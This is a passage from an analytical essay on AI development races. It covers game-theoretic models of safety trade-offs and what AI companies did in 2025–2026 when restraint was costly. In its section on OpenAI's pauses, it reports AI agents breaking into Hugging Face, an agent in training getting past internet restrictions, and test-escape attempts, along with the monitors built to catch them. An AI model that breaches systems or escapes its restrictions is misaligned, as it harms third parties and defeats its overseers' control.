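GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but only without the risk-taking description. Pham and colleagues think the reversal in the second row is probably due to the sorting problem, in which reckless players get to the front. The other model was about equally unsafe in every position. Instructions mattered far more than rank. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

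The models may not have understood the race. In a separate test, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Changing the labels on the choices could also change how it played. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and the findings are better evidence of how far a prompt can steer a model than of what executives at a company that is behind would do.

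### Close races and wide ones

Fernández Domingos and Han relate their experiment to earlier theoretical work, including *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In such models, the advantage of moving first can make unsafe development attractive to each developer even though it makes harm more likely. Fernández Domingos and Han also cite later models, including *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in which uncertainty and rivalry between states lead to risky deployment or too little investment in safety. For a matching clause, it matters whether a narrow gap between the racers is more dangerous than a wide one, which depends largely on whose carelessness can cause the disaster.

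Suppose two companies, A and B, are in a race, and only the winner's system can do harm. Each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its system does no harm if it wins. Each unit of safety slows the company by one unit, and A starts ahead by 0.1. Each company values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 0.5 and a disaster at 0.

If A chose full safety, B could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.9. A would then cut slightly to get back in front, and the two would keep cutting until B would rather let A win. With A at 0.2, B would have to go below 0.1 to win, which would be worth at most 0.1 to B. Letting A win is also worth 0.1 to B, half of A's safety level. So A wins with a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

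| A's head start | A's level of safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.50 or more | 1.00 | None |

The close race is much more dangerous here because the leader has to give up safety to stay in front. With a wide lead, it can be completely safe and still win. Less hostility between the companies also helps. If each valued the other's safe victory at 0.8 instead of 0.5, a head start of 0.1 would be enough for a safety level of 0.5.

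If any company's system can cause the disaster, whether or not that company wins, the leader's caution no longer protects anyone from a careless laggard. In the worked game, a laggard is harder to restrain the more it loses by accepting its position, so a wider gap can be more dangerous, at least while the laggard still thinks it can catch up. This is compatible with the earlier argument that a narrow gap tempts the leader. Which effect matters more depends on whether the main danger is the first very powerful system or an accident or theft at any of several companies.

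Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is ahead covers the case of a wide gap, but it binds only the leader. In the example where only the winner can cause a disaster, a leader with a large head start chooses full safety without any promise. The commitment would then require what the company already had reason to do, and it would lapse just as the gap narrowed and the temptation to cut safety grew. It is more useful if the leader would otherwise rush ahead, whether for reasons such as money or because it underrates the danger.

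Companies can also face different numbers of rivals. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the earlier race model by Han and colleagues on networks, where each team races only against its neighbors and tends to copy those that do well. When every team had the same number of neighbors, the results barely changed. When a few teams had a great many neighbors, safe play spread over a much wider range of risks in short races. The best-connected teams favored safety in these races, and the others followed them. In long races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, the best-connected teams favored speed.

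Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some of the best-connected teams permanently safe. In the long race, converting only the best-connected team out of a thousand was usually enough to make the whole population safe. This was true even at low levels of risk, where, in the model, faster development is better for the teams collectively. Similarly, the central player in Skyrms's stag hunt could get everyone around it to switch by switching first.

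These teams are influential partly because they take part in more races and so can earn more in total, which makes others want to copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's earnings by its number of neighbors, most of the effect disappeared. The teams also had only two strategies, always safe and always unsafe, so none of them could match a rival. The handful of companies at the frontier nearly all compete with one another, which is closer to the network where everyone is connected to everyone else. That network lacks the unequal connections that favored safety.

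## What companies did when restraint was costly, 2025–2026

Outsiders can't observe the payoffs and beliefs on which the four views differ, so they have to judge from what companies did when holding back meant giving something up. There isn't much evidence of this kind, and most of it comes from August to November 2026.

### Whether anyone has used a clause

By early December 2026, no company appears to have said publicly that it was using a matching clause. OpenAI had not announced that it was weakening its safeguards because a rival went without them. Anthropic had not attributed a delay to its rivals' safety measures or to its own lead.

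OpenAI promised to acknowledge any change it made under its clause, so its silence is fairly good evidence that it has made none. OpenAI could still have become more lenient through its Safety Advisory Group, which can take rivals' weak safeguards into account without an announcement. Anthropic's silence about its joining clause is much weaker evidence, because the clause covers only highly capable models. Anthropic said only in the weeks before 30 November that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

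No company has cited its clause, which fits both the view that the clauses deter rivals and the view that they change nothing, because companies never have to use a clause that deters and have no reason to cite one that has no effect. It fits less well with the view that companies will use the clauses as excuses, since OpenAI gave up training time in August and September without citing its own. But OpenAI may have been unable to use its clause, which requires rigorous confirmation that a rival lacks comparable safeguards. On 30 November, OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies kept comparable standards.

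### What each step depended on

The companies did take some costly steps, and they proposed larger ones.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the 28th | OpenAI's own safeguards |
| 12 September | Anthropic promised outside evaluators access like an employee's | Nothing |
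| 12 September | OpenAI promised the same | Anthropic had just done so |
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI's own safeguards |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a White House accord on audits and controls | Nothing, but they signed together |
| 22 November | OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common capability limits | Agreement among developers |
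| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Anthropic's own progress on security and alignment |
| 30 November | Anthropic's chief executive proposed a compulsory wait before a new model helps build its successor | A federal law |

Companies gave up training time only for steps that depended on their own safety work, while steps that depended on other companies either required less sacrifice or were still only proposals.

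### OpenAI's two pauses

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it was preparing to deploy. It announced the pause on 18 August, and its *Path to Astra* later described the longer hold on the company's largest run. The second pause followed an incident on 20 September in which, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot.

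OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it has not given a figure. That month it also abandoned the release of Astra's successor, which had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

Anthropic slowed down that summer too, announcing on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It had had accidents of its own, so it may not have been matching OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, months before OpenAI's first pause. The two companies also built similar tools. OpenAI's monitoring alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior and triggers an automatic pause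 if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and ends the task.

No rival's conduct triggered these pauses, so they support the claim that racing is already dangerous for the company that does it. But an accident also gives a company more reason to stop, because it can expect lawsuits if its agents keep attacking other people's systems. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The pauses are therefore better evidence that a company will stop after something has gone wrong than that it will stop beforehand.

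### A pledge that a rival matched

In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must decide the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for voluntary slowdowns until companies had shared safety standards.

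Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. This mainly gave others a way to check on the company. He did not commit it to slowing down alone. Limits on the rate of progress were to come from coordination among companies in democratic countries, partly with government support, and then from agreements with other governments.

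Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised evaluators with similar access. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to reassure a rival, because a company could keep training the models that give it a lead.

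Google's position was less clear. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support for the proposal. But according to Outlook India, Google did not endorse a slowdown, and its leaders continued to emphasize acceleration.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His position is close to the view that promises are unnecessary because each company already has its own reasons to be careful. But a company that holds that view can still race if it thinks the danger is small.

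### Whether the evaluators are in place

By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access.

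OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of OpenAI's models.

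Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of what Altman promised. For example, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz later wrote that neither company was giving evaluators the full access that "employee-like" implies.

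This is the best evidence in the record for the assurance view. One company moved first, and its closest rival, OpenAI, made the same promise the same day and began to carry it out about two months later. But OpenAI did somewhat less than it had promised, much like the Zurich students who gave slightly less than they saw others give. It also had other reasons to act. It presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's pledge.

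The arrangements may also be too slow to deter a secret breach. The earlier estimate, in which evaluators cut the response lag to three and a half months, assumed that rivals would hear of a breach within weeks. Apollo plans two reports from a four-month assessment, and a rival that waited until the assessment ended would already have lost a third of the time in a one-year contest. METR's arrangement at Anthropic could work faster because METR can report on incidents, but rivals would still have to learn enough from what it published.

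### An accord about audits

Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House accord of 29 September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, which the administration was considering making binding. Zuckerberg spoke in favor of it there, saying people needed confidence that the technology worked as intended. He could support it without changing his mind about a slowdown, because the accord was about checking models, not delaying them. President Trump had already rejected a slowdown.

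The companies later agreed on deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

The accord includes the American companies that had promised least. This matters because one unrestrained rival can keep Anthropic's joining clause from applying. If the auditors find good safeguards at Google, Meta and xAI and are free to publish their findings, Anthropic would have some of the evidence its clause requires. But the accord does not include Chinese developers. Alberto reports that after Amodei's essay, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

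### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November Pachocki proposed limits that every developer would commit not to cross until people could better understand and monitor AI behavior. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. OpenAI reports its logarithm. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's main test data. OpenAI says that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8, and it expects more between 0.68 and 0.7.

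A common limit would work like a joining clause with a numerical threshold. Companies would not have to argue about what "highly capable" means, and if they all published comparable scores, each could see how close the others were to the limit. But Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). No other developer is reported to have agreed to the proposal. If nobody is bound until everyone agrees, each company can support it and continue development.

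Pachocki acknowledged weaknesses in using perplexity as the measure. Companies test on different data, and a model that reasons for longer can become more capable without its perplexity changing. A company could respect the limit and still race by other means, so under the proposal the limits should use other measurements too.

OpenAI published its own scores without waiting for anyone else. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki accepted that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. OpenAI gave up some secrecy, but it did not commit to stopping at any particular score.

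### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. No incident or credible threat of one caused the delay, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is therefore better evidence of willingness to hold back than OpenAI's pauses.

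Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, which delayed some launches and lost it sales. Constantin reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several of its most senior people working on capabilities.

Google, meanwhile, kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's progress to self-improvement the day before Anthropic announced its delay. None of this shows that Google had dropped any safeguards, since a company can release models quickly and still be restrained in the sense used here if it does the safety work that the risk calls for.

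Still, Anthropic held back for six weeks while a close rival was visibly moving fast and had not endorsed a slowdown. Fear of being the only one to wait did not stop it, as it would have stopped a company that held back only when it was sure of its rivals. The delay also falls outside Anthropic's three scenarios, though its policy leaves room for a pause in other circumstances. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the company's recent steps voluntary and unilateral.

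But holding back for six weeks is a small risk. In the worked game, a company that does so during a one-year contest while its rival races loses about 0.12, compared with 1 for holding back all year. The delay would still use up almost half of a typical three-month lead. A company might well hold back for six weeks on its own but refuse to do so for a year.

### What companies would do only together

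Under its new waiting period, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier to improve future models for 14 days after training it, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait. Anthropic's own wait is roughly a fifth as long. Amodei calls it an experiment that may grow longer, but for now the gap suggests that Anthropic's private interest in safety is enough to motivate only part of the restraint it thinks necessary.

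OpenAI made a similar distinction the same day. It called for requiring companies to demonstrate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and argued that shared standards would let progress continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". OpenAI was objecting to having to restrain itself alone, which a company would want to avoid in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

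Calls for legislation support the view that promises alone are not enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued in June that transparency was no longer sufficient, and Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But companies could want a law in either game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the law would need to make racing less profitable, while in a stag hunt it would only need to assure each company that the others will hold back.

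The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set standards voluntarily until there is a law, and that this will go better if embedded evaluators can verify them. Verification without penalties can help in a stag hunt, or where companies can respond to what the evaluators find, but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Amodei therefore seems to believe that companies would hold back for longer if they could trust each other to do the same.

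### Investors and other motives

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. If investors had expected the delay to seriously damage the business, the price should have fallen, other things being equal. The worked game assumes that a company does worse by holding back alone than by joining a race. If a short delay leaves a company better off, it will hold back whatever its rivals do, and a matching clause adds nothing.

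One day's share price can't show that. Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks, and its shares may have risen for unrelated reasons. Investors may have welcomed the prospect of regulation or thought a safer model would sell better. They were also judging a delay that Anthropic can end when it chooses, which is very different from staying behind for a year. The share price also leaves out most of the harm a catastrophe would do to other people.

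Some people read Amodei's September essay as marketing before the share sale. Outlook India found no evidence that he had timed it for that purpose. Marketing is also a weaker explanation for the November delay, because Anthropic had already raised $81 billion by then, though a listed company still benefits from a good reputation. Others suspect that large companies want rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that such rules let incumbents shut others out. That could explain why a company calls for a law, but it is a poor explanation for giving up six weeks of its own training.

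The costly steps also came mostly from the leading companies. Alberto describes Anthropic and OpenAI as dominating progress at the frontier, and a leader has more to gain from restraint that preserves the existing order. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* uses Boeing to show what can happen when a company is trying to catch up. Under pressure from Airbus, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. Meta's delay of Muse is a partial exception among the AI companies. Still, a few months of restraint by two leaders is weak evidence of what a company further behind would do.
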